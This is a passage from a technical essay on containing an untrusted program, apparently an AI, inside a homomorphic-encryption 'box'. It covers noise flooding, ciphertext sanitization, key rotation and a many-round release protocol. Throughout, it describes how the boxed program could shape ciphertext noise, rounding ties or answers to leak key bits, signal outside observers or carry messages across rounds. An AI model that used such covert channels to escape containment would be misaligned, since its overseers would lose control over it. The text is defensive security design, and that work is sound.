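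Guo and colleagues also tested noise that depends on the ciphertext. Li and Micciancio had suggested computing g from the ciphertext and a secret, so that decrypting one ciphertext repeatedly always returns the same value and averaging doesn't help. Cheon, Hong and Kim (2020), in *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice*, suggested that much smaller noise might be enough if observers could get decryptions only of fresh ciphertexts. But an observer can request decryptions of 2c, 3c, 4c and so on instead of repeating c. Each of these ciphertexts gets new flooding noise, but the noise it already contains is a known multiple of the noise in c. The observer can therefore divide each result by its multiplier and average out the flooding noise. Against HElib, which uses this kind of noise, the attack would take millions of decryptions, so it is a threat to an automatic service but hardly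 to a box with one release a day.

### Long computations in an approximate scheme

A worst-case t is harder to obtain for an approximate scheme than for an exact one. In CKKS, bootstrapping allows more multiplications but doesn't remove the error already in the message, because that error is indistinguishable from the message itself. Errors can therefore build up over an entire run.

For example, a program can amplify the difference between two encryptions of the same number. If it doubles the difference 40 times, the correct value is still 0, but the noise is about a trillion times larger. A worst-case bound has to allow for this, so it doubles with every step that might double a value. After 1,000 such steps, no practical amount of flooding could hide the worst-case noise.

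A neural network with encrypted weights has the same problem. If each unit adds up 1,000 inputs, and weights can be as large as 1, one layer can multiply the noise by 1,000. Three layers can multiply it by a billion, or about 2^30, which flooding can still cover in a library with 128-bit arithmetic. Fifty layers can multiply it by about 2^498. Typical weights produce far less noise because many of the errors cancel, but nobody can rely on that unless they trust whoever trained the network. If the weights stay fixed, the key holder can use them to calculate a tighter bound before encrypting them.

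Even the tools for estimating typical noise are incomplete. A reply in the OpenFHE forum thread *How to compute the decryption error probability in CKKS* calls noise estimation an active area of research and says that nobody has yet developed a complete tool for estimating noise in bootstrapping that also evaluates a function.

The interpreter can keep errors small by storing only bits and regularly cleaning them with the formula 3x² − 2x³, which moves values near 0 or 1 closer to those numbers. For example, it turns 0.01 into about 0.0003 and 0.99 into about 0.9997. But it leaves 0.5 unchanged, so the builders must ensure that no operation can produce values near 0.5. This approach is close to Li and Micciancio's suggestion of redefining the operations so that CKKS gives exact results, and it gives up much of the speed that makes approximate arithmetic attractive.

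### What the libraries ask of their users

None of the main libraries makes published CKKS results provably safe by default. OpenFHE's *Security Notes for Homomorphic Encryption*, as of June 2026, say that the default settings tolerate at least 128 decryptions of the same or related ciphertexts, and at least 10,000 in practice. Users can raise this number with a compile-time setting. Allowing 100 times as many decryptions reduces precision by about 3.3 bits. The notes add that neither setting achieves provable IND-CPA-D security. A box's results are related ciphertexts if they all draw on the same encrypted memory, so its builders should count all of them towards the limit.

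For provable security, OpenFHE offers a mode that requires running every computation twice. The first run estimates the noise, and the second produces the result and adds flooding noise based on that estimate. Users have to pass the estimate to the second run themselves. According to OpenFHE's *Program Listing for File ckksrns-pke.cpp*, the decryption procedure adds this noise only if the user has switched on both the flooding mode and its evaluation phase. A reply in the forum thread *Support for NOISE_FLOODING_MULTIPARTY in threshold CKKS?* tells users to compile the library with 128-bit arithmetic for the second run and, if several people hold shares of the key, to multiply the noise estimate by the number of holders.

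A noise estimate from a trial run isn't safe for an untrusted program, which may behave differently in the real run even when the question is the same. The program can use the sign of such a noise difference as a coin toss and amplify noise only on heads. There is then a one in four chance that the trial run is quiet and the real run is noisy. Measuring the noise separately for each question would also make σ depend on the data, as in PALISADE's first countermeasure. The builders should therefore enter their own worst-case bound instead of the measured estimate.

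HElib keeps a worst-case bound on the error in each ciphertext, which protected it from the attack that broke OpenFHE. By default, it adds noise only about as large as this bound, but the proof requires billions of times more. Users can increase the noise by lowering the precision of the output. HElib also lets users replace the bound with their own measurement, which Guo and colleagues warn could make their attack possible.

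Lattigo lets users choose how many bits of precision to keep when they decode a result to share, but they have to work out the right number from their own noise estimate. It rounds the result without first adding random noise, so a program that can produce rounding ties can still leak information. Guo and colleagues report that SEAL doesn't allow users to share decrypted CKKS results. SEAL can't enforce this rule once it has returned a result, so anyone who builds a box with it has to add the flooding step.

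### Flooding, rounding or an exact scheme

Flooding works best with a short, fixed circuit whose worst-case noise the builders can calculate. An application-aware estimate allows a smaller σ, but only if the circuit enforces every condition on the inputs.

Key holders should round each result after flooding it with noise, whatever bound they use. Rounding can't make the release more revealing, because an observer could round an unrounded result anyway. It also limits how much the program can write into the result, since an unrounded 64-bit number can hold a longer message than a 16-bit one.

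Flooding before rounding solves the problem of ties. With σ at 2^36.5 times t, a verdict of exactly 0.5 becomes almost a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, and the original noise changes the odds by less than 2^(−37). An honest verdict close to 0 or 1 still rounds correctly as long as σ is much smaller than 0.5.

For a box that runs a long program and publishes short answers, an exact scheme seems the better choice. It needs no noise flooding, and bootstrapping keeps its noise below a fixed bound even if the program's operations are chosen to increase it. CKKS is attractive when the program is a shallow neural network and an approximate number is good enough as the answer. In that case, losing about 47 bits of precision may be a smaller drawback than using exact arithmetic.

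## Sanitizing ciphertexts before decryption

The key holder floods a result only after decrypting it, so the original noise has already appeared on their device. In an exact scheme, the noise also appears there until the final step of decryption rounds it away. The program can influence this noise through its data, so it might use the noise to signal to a key holder who is supposed to see only a one-bit answer. In the toy scheme, the noise in a correct result takes one of 23 values, so a program that could set it exactly could send up to 5.5 bits per result, including the answer. Real programs have only rough control over the noise, but they can still send an extra bit by choosing between low and high noise.

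*Sanitization* removes this signal. Before decryption, someone replaces the program's output ciphertext with a new one that encrypts the same message but whose noise does not depend on how the program computed the original.

### What sanitization guarantees

A sanitization procedure uses only public material, not the secret key. It must preserve the message. If two ciphertexts decrypt to the same message, their sanitized versions must also be almost impossible to distinguish, even for someone with the secret key and unlimited computing power.

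The usual measure is the *statistical distance* between two probability distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each possible outcome. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. It is also the largest advantage anyone can have in distinguishing them from one sample. Distances add up over several results, so at 2⁻⁸⁰ per result, a million results give an advantage of at most about 2⁻⁶⁰.

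Cryptographers developed sanitization for a different purpose, called *circuit privacy*. In *Circuit Privacy for FHEW/TFHE-Style Fully Homomorphic Encryption in Practice*, Kluczniak gives the example of a server that runs a confidential neural network on a customer's encrypted data. The customer has the key and could look for traces of the network in the noise of the result. In the box, the program's encrypted run takes the place of the confidential network.

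Sanitization hides how a result was computed, but it does not make the value before rounding safe to publish. Suppose sanitization turns the toy ciphertext with a = (10, 7) and b = 86 into one with a = (50, 31) and b = 43. The key (3, 5) gives ⟨a, s⟩ = 305, which is 14 modulo 97, so the value before rounding is 43 − 14 = 29. An observer who sees the new ciphertext and 29 can write down 50x + 31y = 14 modulo 97, an exact equation for the key (x, y). Flooding the decrypted result prevents this.

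An approximate scheme therefore still needs flooding. The methods below rely on bootstrapping to remove the old noise. Bootstrapping doesn't do that in CKKS, so these methods don't even hide the history of a CKKS result.

### Bootstrapping and adding noise in turn

Adding a fresh encryption of zero to a result replaces the list a with one that looks random. It also adds new noise, but the old noise remains. Hiding the old noise in a single step would require an enormous amount of new noise.

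Bootstrapping alone isn't enough either. Kluczniak points out that the input ciphertext and the evaluation key completely determine its output, even though the process resembles decrypting a message and encrypting it again. Two ciphertexts of the same message generally produce different outputs, and a key holder might be able to tell which output came from which ciphertext.

Léo Ducas and Damien Stehlé combined the two operations in 2016 in a method that Kluczniak calls a washing machine. Each cycle bootstraps the ciphertext to bring its noise into a known range, then adds a fresh encryption of zero with moderate noise.

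Suppose bootstrapping always leaves noise between −10 and 10. In the worst case, two histories lead to noise of −10 and 10. The evaluator adds an encryption of zero whose noise is a random whole number from −40 to 40. The total lies between −50 and 30 for one history and between −30 and 50 for the other. Each range contains 81 equally likely values, and the two share the 61 values from −30 to 30, so the statistical distance is 20/81, or about 0.25.

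We can match up the random choices so that both histories arrive at the same ciphertext in 61 of 81 cases. From then on they stay identical, because bootstrapping treats identical ciphertexts identically. In the other 20 cases, the next bootstrapping may again leave noise of −10 and 10, but the next addition makes the same fraction of these cases coincide. After k cycles the distance is at most (20/81)ᵏ, or about 0.06 after two cycles, 0.0009 after five and less than 2⁻⁸⁰ after 40.

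The noise never exceeds 50 in this procedure, so a rounding limit just above 50 is enough. Reaching a distance of 2⁻⁸⁰ with a single addition would require noise of up to about 10²⁵ and an even larger rounding limit. The builders can also choose a noise range between these two. If the added noise ranges from −10,000 to 10,000, each cycle shrinks the distance by a factor of about 1,000, so nine cycles are enough.

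Ducas and Stehlé estimated that 8 to 16 cycles would be enough for FHEW, a predecessor of TFHE, but urged caution about the estimate. Kluczniak later found that bootstrapping with those settings fails too often for the guarantee to hold and, more generally, reports that versions using polynomials with 1,024 coefficients or fewer cannot achieve more than 30 bits of statistical security. Many fast implementations use polynomials of that size, so builders who want to sanitize results may need larger ones.

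### Randomizing the bootstrapping itself

Putting the randomness inside the homomorphic operations takes less computation. To multiply a number from a ciphertext by an encrypted key bit, the evaluator splits the number into digits, multiplies each digit by a ciphertext from the evaluation key, and adds up the products. The result's noise is the sum of each digit times its ciphertext's noise. Normally each number has only one set of digits, so the number determines the noise.

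The number 11, for example, is 1 + 2 + 8 in binary. If the evaluator may also use digits other than 0 and 1, it can write 11 as −1 + 4 + 8, or as 3 × 1 + 8. Suppose the evaluation-key ciphertexts for 1, 2, 4 and 8 have noise 1, −2, 2 and 3. The binary digits give noise of 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. The other two ways of writing 11 give −1 + 2 + 3 = 4 and 3 + 3 = 6. The product is correct in every case, but its noise depends on which way of writing 11 is randomly chosen.

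In *FHE Circuit Privacy Almost For Free*, Bourse, Del Pino and colleagues (2016) proved that if the evaluator draws the number's digits from a suitable bell curve and adds a little extra noise, the total noise no longer depends on the number. The extra noise can be small because the random digits already hide most of that dependence. Their result covered circuits of limited depth, and according to Kluczniak they neither proposed concrete parameters nor implemented it.

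TFHE works with polynomials, for which no equivalent theorem was available. Bourse and Izabachène (2022) extended the technique to polynomials but found the result impractical, so they also proposed a version with a weaker guarantee that holds only against attackers with limited computing power. Kluczniak, who developed a competing method, estimates that preparing the random ciphertexts for one bootstrapping in their scheme would take 7.6 hours. With those ciphertexts prepared in advance, sanitizing a ciphertext took between 4.68 and 21 seconds.

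Kluczniak does not need the missing theorem because, at the end of TFHE bootstrapping, the evaluator takes a single coefficient out of the polynomial. The noise in this coefficient is an ordinary sum of digits times key noise, so a version of the 2016 proof applies. One randomized bootstrapping, followed by adding a fresh encryption of zero, is then enough to sanitize the ciphertext.

Kluczniak compared this method with the washing machine on a laptop processor, using two kinds of arithmetic:

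| Method | Arithmetic | Bootstrappings | Distance after each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized | whole numbers | 1 | 2⁻⁸⁰ | 1.36 s |
| Repeated | whole numbers | 5 | 2⁻¹⁶ | 2.03 s |
| Randomized | floating point | 1 | 2⁻⁸⁰ | 1.33 s |
| Repeated | floating point | 12 | 2⁻⁶·⁶ | 7.10 s |

An ordinary bootstrapping took 0.14 seconds with whole numbers and 0.27 seconds with floating point. The randomized method needs 69 to 186 megabytes of additional public material. Kluczniak cut its running time to about 0.9 seconds by drawing random numbers faster, but the security proof doesn't cover that variant.

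*Practical TFHE Ciphertext Sanitization for Oblivious Circuit Evaluation* (Hwang, 2025) describes a simpler procedure that leaves the bootstrapping unchanged and only lightly randomizes its input and output. If these steps are as fast as Hwang suggests, sanitization should take only slightly longer than an ordinary bootstrapping.

Faster hardware may favour the washing machine, because that method can use any existing bootstrapping software without changing its internals. Based on Zama's own figure in *Bootstrapping TFHE Ciphertexts in Less Than One Millisecond*, five cycles might take only a few milliseconds on powerful graphics processors, although sanitization could require slower settings.

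Any of these running times is acceptable for a box because only the released ciphertexts need sanitizing. Sanitizing a one-bit verdict adds a second or two to a round that may take days. A 10,000-bit answer, with each bit in its own ciphertext, would take 3.8 hours at 1.36 seconds per bit, but several processors can share the work.

### Who might see the noise

A single key holder can see the noise by inspecting their own device. The box's builders may want to protect this person from the program, because someone who can decrypt everything could help it more than anyone else. Sanitization limits the program to the messages that the answer format allows. This protection fails if the key holder also has access to the evaluator, where they can decrypt the program's memory directly.

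When several people hold shares of the key, each may see the value before rounding, so they still have to mask their contributions. However, they no longer have to worry that the program has shaped the noise that the masks hide. *Error-Simulatable Sanitization for TFHE and Applications* (Smart and Walter, 2025) shows that the randomized bootstrapping of Bourse and Izabachène leaves an error that somebody without the key can simulate. The paper uses this result to extend to TFHE a method in which a server helps the key holders decrypt. The method was previously limited to schemes with a larger modulus.

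Simulating the error without the key is a stronger property than hiding the ciphertext's history. Ordinary sanitization ensures that two histories produce the same noise distribution under a given key, but that distribution might still vary from key to key. If anyone can simulate the error without the key, the error's value on its own reveals nothing new about the key.

Physical measurements can also reveal the noise. A decryption device's power consumption can depend on the numbers it processes, including the value before rounding. Without sanitization, the program can influence that value, and someone who controls the evaluator may be able to pick ciphertexts that make the measurements more informative. Sanitization replaces the ciphertext with a random encryption of the same message, but the device still multiplies the numbers in each ciphertext by the same key. An attacker who knows those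 numbers may learn the key from enough measurements, so the device needs shielding with or without sanitization.

### Wrong messages and failed bootstrappings

A ciphertext whose noise is already too large decrypts to the wrong message, and sanitization preserves that message. In the earlier toy example, an encryption of 1 with noise 14 has the value 38 before rounding, so it decrypts to 2. Bootstrapping performs the same rounding under encryption and produces a clean encryption of 2.

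Sanitization makes the error harder to detect. A key holder who measured the noise in the original ciphertext would have found it 10 away from the nearest message and might have refused to release the result, but after sanitization the noise looks normal. An observer can still infer from the released error that the original noise was large, so attacks based on wrong answers continue to work. The builders need a worst-case noise bound for everything that happens before sanitization, because measuring the noise at decryption only checks the sanitization step.

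Sanitization can also introduce errors, because every bootstrapping can fail. The chance of failure adds to the statistical distance, and further cycles can't reduce it. Kluczniak calculated that in the whole-number version of the washing machine, the failure rate is 2⁻¹⁹⁸ when a ciphertext can hold any of four possible messages, 2⁻⁶⁹ for five and 2⁻²⁰ for six. With six messages, five cycles could fail with a probability of up to about 2⁻¹⁸, which makes a statistical distance of 2⁻⁸⁰ meaningless. Builders who release one-bit verdicts can avoid this problem by keeping the number of possible messages small.

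The program's chosen message also passes through unchanged, so the circuit has to enforce the answer format before sanitization.

### Fresh randomness and a separate machine

The guarantee assumes that the random numbers are new each time and unknown to the key holder. Suppose somebody adds the same encryption of zero, with noise 4, to two toy results with noise −3 and 6. The key holder finds noise of 1 and 10. Subtracting these cancels the shared randomness and gives 9, the difference between the original noise values.

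The random numbers must also come from outside the encrypted computation. If the program supplied them, it could choose them to carry a message. A dishonest operator of the evaluator could do the same, or skip sanitization, and the key holder couldn't tell from the ciphertext.

One solution is to put a separate machine without the key between the evaluator and the key holder. The machine checks that the result comes from the permitted computation, sanitizes it and passes on only the new ciphertext. If the builders want to compare the outputs of several evaluators, the machine should do so before sanitizing them, because sanitizing with different random numbers produces different ciphertexts even if the evaluators are honest.

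The key holders must not receive the original ciphertext, even in a log, because they could decrypt it and see the noise that sanitization was supposed to hide. This conflicts with the earlier advice that key holders check the log themselves. They can instead appoint auditors who have no share of the key. If the separate machine records the random numbers it used, the auditors can repeat the sanitization and confirm the result, but they must keep those numbers from the key holders.

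The key pair must also be well formed. A dishonest key holder could generate a malformed evaluation key that lets traces of a ciphertext's history survive sanitization. Hwang proposes a zero-knowledge proof to show others that the public keys are well formed without revealing the secret key. The people who run the box don't need this proof if they already trust the key holder to generate the keys.

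### When an exact scheme needs sanitization

Sanitization gives no further protection against an observer who sees only ciphertexts and published answers if the scheme is exact, its noise bound is sound, and one trusted device decrypts the results, rounds them and erases everything else. Correct answers reveal nothing about the key, and the noise never leaves the device. The additional bootstrapping would only add another chance of error.

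Sanitization is useful when someone can see more than the rounded answer. That person might be a key holder who decrypts on an ordinary computer, a group member who works with other members' partial results, or a staff member who reads a log of measured noise. The noise bound shows that the answer is correct, but the program can still vary the noise within the permitted range.

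## Changing keys between rounds

The defences so far limit how much each release reveals about the secret key, but leaks add up as long as the key stays the same. The key holder can stop this by replacing the key. Each new key has its own decryption budget.

Releases made under an old key don't help an observer find the new one. An attacker could produce similar releases alone by generating their own key, running a program under it and decrypting the results. If such releases made the new key easier to find, it would be just as easy to find without the real ones.

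The argument fails if the keys are related. TLS 1.3, which protects much of the web's traffic, computes each new secret from the previous one, according to slides by CFRG, a research group on internet cryptography. Anyone who finds one secret can compute the later ones. TLS works this way because two computers have to arrive at the same new key. In a box, only the key holder needs the secret key, so they can generate each new key from fresh random numbers.

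### How much a new key helps

The benefit of changing keys depends on how fast the risk grows with use. In *Increasing the Lifetime of a Key*, Abdalla and Bellare (2000) proved that changing keys lets users of ordinary encryption safely encrypt more data in total. In many ordinary schemes, the chance of a successful attack grows with the square of the amount of data encrypted under one key. On an arbitrary scale, encrypting 1,000 units under one key gives a risk of 1,000² = 1,000,000. With ten keys for 100 units each, the risks add up to 10 × 100² = 100,000, a tenth as much.

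The guessing bound for a box grows much faster, because each extra bit in the transcript can double the observer's chance of finding the key. If that chance is 2⁻¹²⁸ without any releases, 96 bits of releases under one key can raise it to 2⁻³², or about one in four billion. If the key holder spreads the same 96 bits evenly over three unconnected keys, the chance of finding at least one of them is at most 3 × 2⁻⁹⁶, or about 2⁻⁹⁴.

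Changing keys helps less with noise flooding. The bound on total divergence grows only in proportion to the number of releases, so it is the same whether those releases use one key or ten. Changing keys can still limit how many rounds an observer can read after finding one key.

### Starting each round without memory

In the simplest procedure, the key holder generates a new key for every round, encrypts the original program and the question, decrypts one answer and erases the key. Nothing passes from one round to the next except what people put into the next question. The program can't store part of a message for a later round or record which data caused a decryption error, although it can follow a plan already in its code.

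The key holder has to erase only the secret key and the random numbers used for encryption. Old ciphertexts can stay on the evaluator, since no one can read them without breaking the encryption.

Suppose the program and its data take one megabyte, or eight million bits. With a 630-bit TFHE key and 32-bit numbers, each encrypted bit takes about 2.5 kilobytes, so together they take about 20 gigabytes. The key holder can send much less than this, because the list a in each ciphertext is random and the evaluator can generate it from a short public seed. That leaves one four-byte number to send per bit, or 32 megabytes.

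Each new secret key also needs a new evaluation key. *KeyMemRT Compiler and Runtime* (2026) notes that the data owner has to supply much of the evaluation key, because making it requires the secret key. Schemes that pack many numbers into one ciphertext need a separate key for every distance by which the circuit shifts those numbers. *CHEHAB RL* (2026) puts each of these keys at several megabytes. A circuit can use fewer keys by combining short shifts into longer ones, but this takes more time and adds noise.

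The main drawback is usually the lost work. A program that needs a month to build up useful intermediate results would have to repeat that month of work in every round.

### Decrypting the state and encrypting it again

The *state* of a program with memory is everything it has stored at the end of a round. The key holder can bring the encrypted state to an isolated device, decrypt it with the old key, encrypt it with the new one and send it back. The device only copies bits and never runs the program.

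Decrypting and re-encrypting the state is fast. If each bit takes a microsecond, a one-megabyte state takes eight seconds. Sending its 20 gigabytes of ciphertext over a ten-gigabit-per-second network connection takes another 16 seconds in each direction.

The drawback is that the program's entire memory appears unencrypted on one device, including every answer that the checker rejected. A curious key holder or anyone who breaks into the device could read it. The device also uses the secret key eight million times, compared with once for a one-bit answer, so someone measuring its power consumption or radiation gets far more data. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano suggested that running such computations on a quantum computer could probably guarantee that nothing leaks this way, but no available quantum computer can handle a state this large.

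Afterwards, the key holder must erase the old key, the decrypted state and the random numbers used to encrypt that state again. Those random numbers include the noise in the new ciphertexts, and an observer who learned the noise would have exact equations about the new key.

The key holder must also check where the state came from, as they do with an answer. Otherwise, an intruder could put the encrypted bits of key 1 into the state. The device would then re-encrypt those bits under key 2, and later answers could release them.

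### Moving the state without decrypting it

In the third procedure, the key holder encrypts key 1 under key 2 and gives the result, called a *transition key*, to the evaluator. The evaluator bootstraps with the transition key instead of a self-encrypted key, which re-encrypts the state under key 2 without revealing its contents to anyone. Gentry's first construction used a chain of keys, each encrypted under the next.

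A faster method, called key switching, skips the rounding. Ko describes how the evaluator splits the numbers in a into digits and combines them with encryptions of the old key under the new one. Take the toy ciphertext with a = (10, 7) and b = 86 under the key (3, 5). Since 10 = 8 + 2 and 7 = 4 + 2 + 1, the evaluator adds up five ciphertexts from the transition key, which contain 8 · 3, 2 · 3, 4 · 5, 2 · 5 and 5. It then subtracts the sum from 86. If each of the five has noise between −1 and 1, the value before rounding is between 16 and 26 instead of exactly 21. It still rounds to 24, so the message remains 1.

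Key switching keeps the old noise, so a release under key 2 can leak information about key 1. If an approximate scheme releases this value without flooding, an observer can subtract it from the old b = 86 and learn 10x + 7y to within 5. With only the old ciphertext and its message, the observer would have had a margin of 11. Bootstrapping in an exact scheme avoids this leak because it removes the old noise.

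Bootstrapping takes longer, however. Kluczniak measured 0.14 seconds per bit on a laptop, and at that speed moving eight million bits would take 13 days on one processor. At one millisecond per bit on powerful graphics processors, it would take a little over two hours. An interpreter that hides which memory cell it changes already has to rewrite every cell at every step, so the move should take about as long as one such step.

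The key holder can erase key 1 once the last release under it is out and the transition key is ready, because the evaluator needs only public material to move the state. But anyone who has a copy of the transition key and later finds key 2 can still recover key 1. Deleting the transition key after the move may not prevent this, because an observer may already have copied it.

### A chain of three keys

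Suppose a box runs for 60 rounds, using key 1 for the first 20, key 2 for the next 20 and key 3 for the last 20. An observer has recorded all the ciphertexts and both transition keys. The first transition key contains key 1 encrypted under key 2, and the second contains key 2 encrypted under key 3.

If the observer finds key 3, they can decrypt the copy of key 2, use it to decrypt the copy of key 1, and read all 60 rounds. If they find key 1 instead, they can read the first 20 rounds but cannot decrypt anything encrypted under key 2. They also know that one of the transition keys contains key 1, but ordinary encryption is supposed to remain secure when an attacker knows some of the messages.

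Finding one key therefore exposes the earlier ones, whereas in TLS finding one secret opens later traffic. If a builder computed each new key from the previous one and also published transition keys, an observer who found any one key could work out all the others.

*Forward secrecy* means that someone who steals today's key can't read yesterday's ciphertexts. Using a chain of transition keys removes this protection. The other two procedures preserve it if the key holder erases the old keys, including backups. If the key is split among five people and any three can decrypt together, at least three must erase their old shares.

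A chain also lets releases under newer keys leak older ones, even though each new key starts with a full decryption budget. An intruder on the evaluator can use the transition keys to carry the encrypted bits of key 1 forward to key 2 and then to key 3. If the intruder gets these bits into the answers, 20 one-bit releases under each of the three keys can reveal 60 bits of key 1 instead of 20. The guessing bound for key 1 must therefore count all 60 releases.

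Admission control prevents this as long as it works, because permitted answers can't contain bits of the transition key. But a budget in bits was appealing because it held even when a forbidden ciphertext got through. To keep that guarantee for every key in the chain, the builders need an overall budget as well as one for each key.

### Running the program forward

An observer who finds key 1 may be able to work out what happens under key 2, even when key 2 remains secure. The following argument doesn't depend on the encryption scheme, but builders should check it against their own design before relying on a key change.

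With key 1, the observer can read the program's code and its complete state at the end of round 20. If the program is deterministic, its next state depends only on its current state and its input. An observer who also knows the question for round 21, perhaps because the operators published it, can then run the program on an ordinary computer and get exactly the state that the evaluator has encrypted under key 2. They can continue in the same way to round 60 if they know the later questions. The random numbers used in encryption don't prevent this, because they change the ciphertexts but not the messages inside.

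The observer's run is also much faster than the original. If encryption slows the computation by a factor of 1,000, work that takes the evaluator a year takes the observer less than nine hours without encryption.

The result for the three-key chain is that any one key can expose everything:

| Key found | Read directly | Read through the chain | Worked out by running forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key 1 | rounds 1–20 | none | rounds 21–60 |
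| Key 2 | rounds 21–40 | rounds 1–20 | rounds 41–60 |
| Key 3 | rounds 41–60 | rounds 1–40 | none needed |

Decrypting and re-encrypting the state fixes only the problem in the third column. Starting each round without memory isn't enough either if the same program runs every time. An observer who finds any one of the keys can read the code and then repeat every round whose input they know.

Secret inputs can stop the observer from following the program. Suppose the key holder adds a random 128-bit number to the input of round 21, encrypted under key 2. If the program's later behaviour depends on the whole number, the observer would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ possibilities. A ten-bit secret would be too short, because the observer could run all 1,024 versions and discard those that don't match the published answers.

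But the program is untrusted, and the interpreter can't force it to make its plans depend on the random number. The observer can also try numbers of their own to learn how the program usually behaves. Confidential data added after the key change is better protected. If new patient records enter in round 21 under key 2, knowing the old state doesn't reveal them, although an observer who knows the program can interpret its answers about them more easily.

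### Keys that encrypt themselves

Gentry's chain can also be proven secure without assuming circular security, which ordinary bootstrapping relies on. Circular security means that no efficient attacker can distinguish a key encrypted under itself from an encryption of an unrelated random key. IND-CPA security doesn't guarantee this, because the attacker in that game has to choose the messages without knowing the secret key.

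In a chain of three keys that don't encrypt themselves, ordinary security is enough. The proof starts at the end of the chain:

1. No ciphertext contains key 3, so IND-CPA security applies to it. Nobody can tell if we replace the encrypted copy of key 2 with an encryption of a random key.
2. Now no ciphertext contains key 2, so we can replace the encrypted copy of key 1 in the same way.
3. Now no ciphertext contains key 1, and the program's encrypted data is as secure as under ordinary encryption.

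If key 3 also encrypted itself, the first step of the proof would fail, because making that ciphertext requires key 3, which an attacker in the IND-CPA game doesn't have.

Each key replacement gives an attacker another small chance to break the encryption. For keys of 630 separately encrypted bits, Gentry's proof limits the advantage of an attack on the three-key chain to at most 3 × 630 = 1,890 times that of an attack on a single encryption, a loss of up to about 11 bits of security.

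Changing keys between rounds doesn't remove the circular assumption if the evaluator still bootstraps within a round, because each round's key is then encrypted under itself. Avoiding the assumption requires a new key for every layer of bootstrapping. If a round has a million layers and each transition key takes 50 megabytes, the keys take 50 terabytes, so using a new key per layer is realistic only for shallow circuits. Alternating between two keys doesn't help, because the evaluator can combine the two encrypted keys to obtain an encryption of the first key under itself.

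Gentry also offered some evidence that publishing a self-encrypted key is safe. In one variant, the key holder publishes an encrypted random number r and hides the secret key with a hash of r. He proved that this is secure if the hash function behaves like a random table. A real hash function is a known program that the evaluator can run under encryption to recover the key in encrypted form, so the proof doesn't fully apply to practical systems.

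### Problems that a new key doesn't solve

Moving the state to a new key preserves the program's memory, so the program can continue a message it began ten rounds earlier. The total length of that message doesn't depend on the number of keys.

Changing the key also doesn't protect ciphertexts that someone has already copied. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) describes a file-storage system in which a key change protects only new files, while existing files keep the key they were encrypted with. Re-encrypting those files would protect the system's own copies from someone who later found the old key, but not copies that had already left the system. A box's old keys must therefore withstand attacks for as long as the program's past states are dangerous or confidential.

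A new key also cannot repair a fault in the scheme itself. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, helped researchers find a mathematical weakness in HAWK, a lattice-based digital signature scheme. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026), the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ for a small test version, and from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for the smaller of the two versions proposed for real use. Replacing one HAWK key with another of the same size would not have restored the security. Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm* reports that HAWK's developer then withdrew it from the US standardization process.

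Anthropic says the attack doesn't extend to lattice cryptography generally, so it isn't evidence against the schemes used for homomorphic encryption. But the model did most of the research in about 60 hours, for around $100,000. Builders should therefore assume that a capable program running under encryption could find a new attack, even without seeing its own ciphertexts. To use the attack, the program would still need to describe it in its answers or have an outside partner who had found the same one.

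### When to change the key

Standards for ordinary encryption measure a key's lifetime by how much data it encrypts. *Re-keying Mechanisms for Symmetric Keys* (Smyshlyaev, 2019) defines the lifetime as the most data that users can safely encrypt under one key. Under an earlier draft from the IRTF, an internet research organization, users should replace a key as soon as it reaches this limit, which should include a safety margin. For one common cipher in TLS 1.3, the IRTF's cryptography group (CFRG) recommends a limit of about 24 million (2²⁴·⁵) full-size records.

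A box should change keys after releasing a fixed number of answers. A monthly schedule might replace a key that has produced no answers, or keep one that has produced thousands. *RaceTEE* (2025), a system for running confidential programs on a blockchain, counts each program's executions. When the count reaches a threshold, protected hardware generates a new key for the program's state. Owners can keep the old keys to trace the state's history, but this sacrifices forward secrecy.

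The builders also have to consider how many keys they will use, because an observer may need to find only one. Suppose the earlier 128-bit box, which answers yes or no or refuses to answer, makes 1,000 releases. If the keys are independent and each covers 30 releases, each key keeps at least 80 bits of security. But 1,000 releases require 34 keys, so the guarantee against an observer finding any of them falls to about 75 bits. With 26 releases per key and 39 keys, the guarantee is about 81 bits. Changing the key after every release raises it to about 116 bits but requires 1,000 evaluation keys.

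For approximate schemes, the interval between key changes also depends on the amount of added noise. *A Re-Keying Game for Encrypted Multi-Agent Control under Persistent Threats* (2026) studies a group of moving agents whose controller computes on encrypted data. More flooding noise makes each key last longer but makes it harder for the agents to keep their formation. The paper therefore schedules key changes according to the leakage accumulated over many decryptions, instead of analysing each decryption separately. A box that gives approximate answers faces a similar trade-off between accuracy and the number of releases per key.

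Besides limiting releases, the builders can limit the number of bootstrappings and the number of times the device uses each key, and change the key when it reaches any of these limits. Every bootstrapping adds to the chance of an error, so a round with a very long computation may need its own key. Physical attacks depend on how often the device uses the key, including for decryptions that nobody publishes. A calendar deadline is also useful, because it limits how long someone who has secretly stolen a key can use it to read new data.

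The program must not be able to influence when keys change. If the key holder changed keys whenever a result looked unusually noisy, the program could trigger a change to signal an observer, who would see the new evaluation key arrive. If the limits are based on a fixed circuit and a fixed number of rounds, the operators can publish the dates of all key changes in advance.

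## A many-round protocol worked through with numbers

The defences can be combined in a box that answers one question a day for 1,000 days. It uses an exact, TFHE-style scheme that encrypts single bits, at a security level of 128. The program runs on a fixed interpreter, and each answer is yes, no or "no answer". The key holder replaces the key every 20 rounds, so the run needs 50 keys.

With each new key, the program restarts from its original code and has no memory of earlier series. This wastes some work but keeps the 50 keys unconnected, unlike the keys in a chain.

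One device has the secret key. Three evaluators, run by different organizations, do the computing. Outsiders without the key should be able to check as much of this as possible.

### From question to release

Before the first round, the builders publish the circuit, the worst-case noise calculation, the dates of all releases and key changes, and the rules for handling a failed check. The protocol then has eight steps. The first and last happen once per key, and the other six happen every round.

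1. *New key.* The device generates a secret key from fresh random numbers and encrypts the program. It signs a record with the key's serial number and fingerprints of the evaluation key and the encrypted program. An outsider can check that the key changed on the right day but has to trust the device that the new key is random.
2. *Question.* The device encrypts the day's question and signs a fingerprint of the ciphertext before sending it to the evaluators. Nobody can then swap the question unnoticed.
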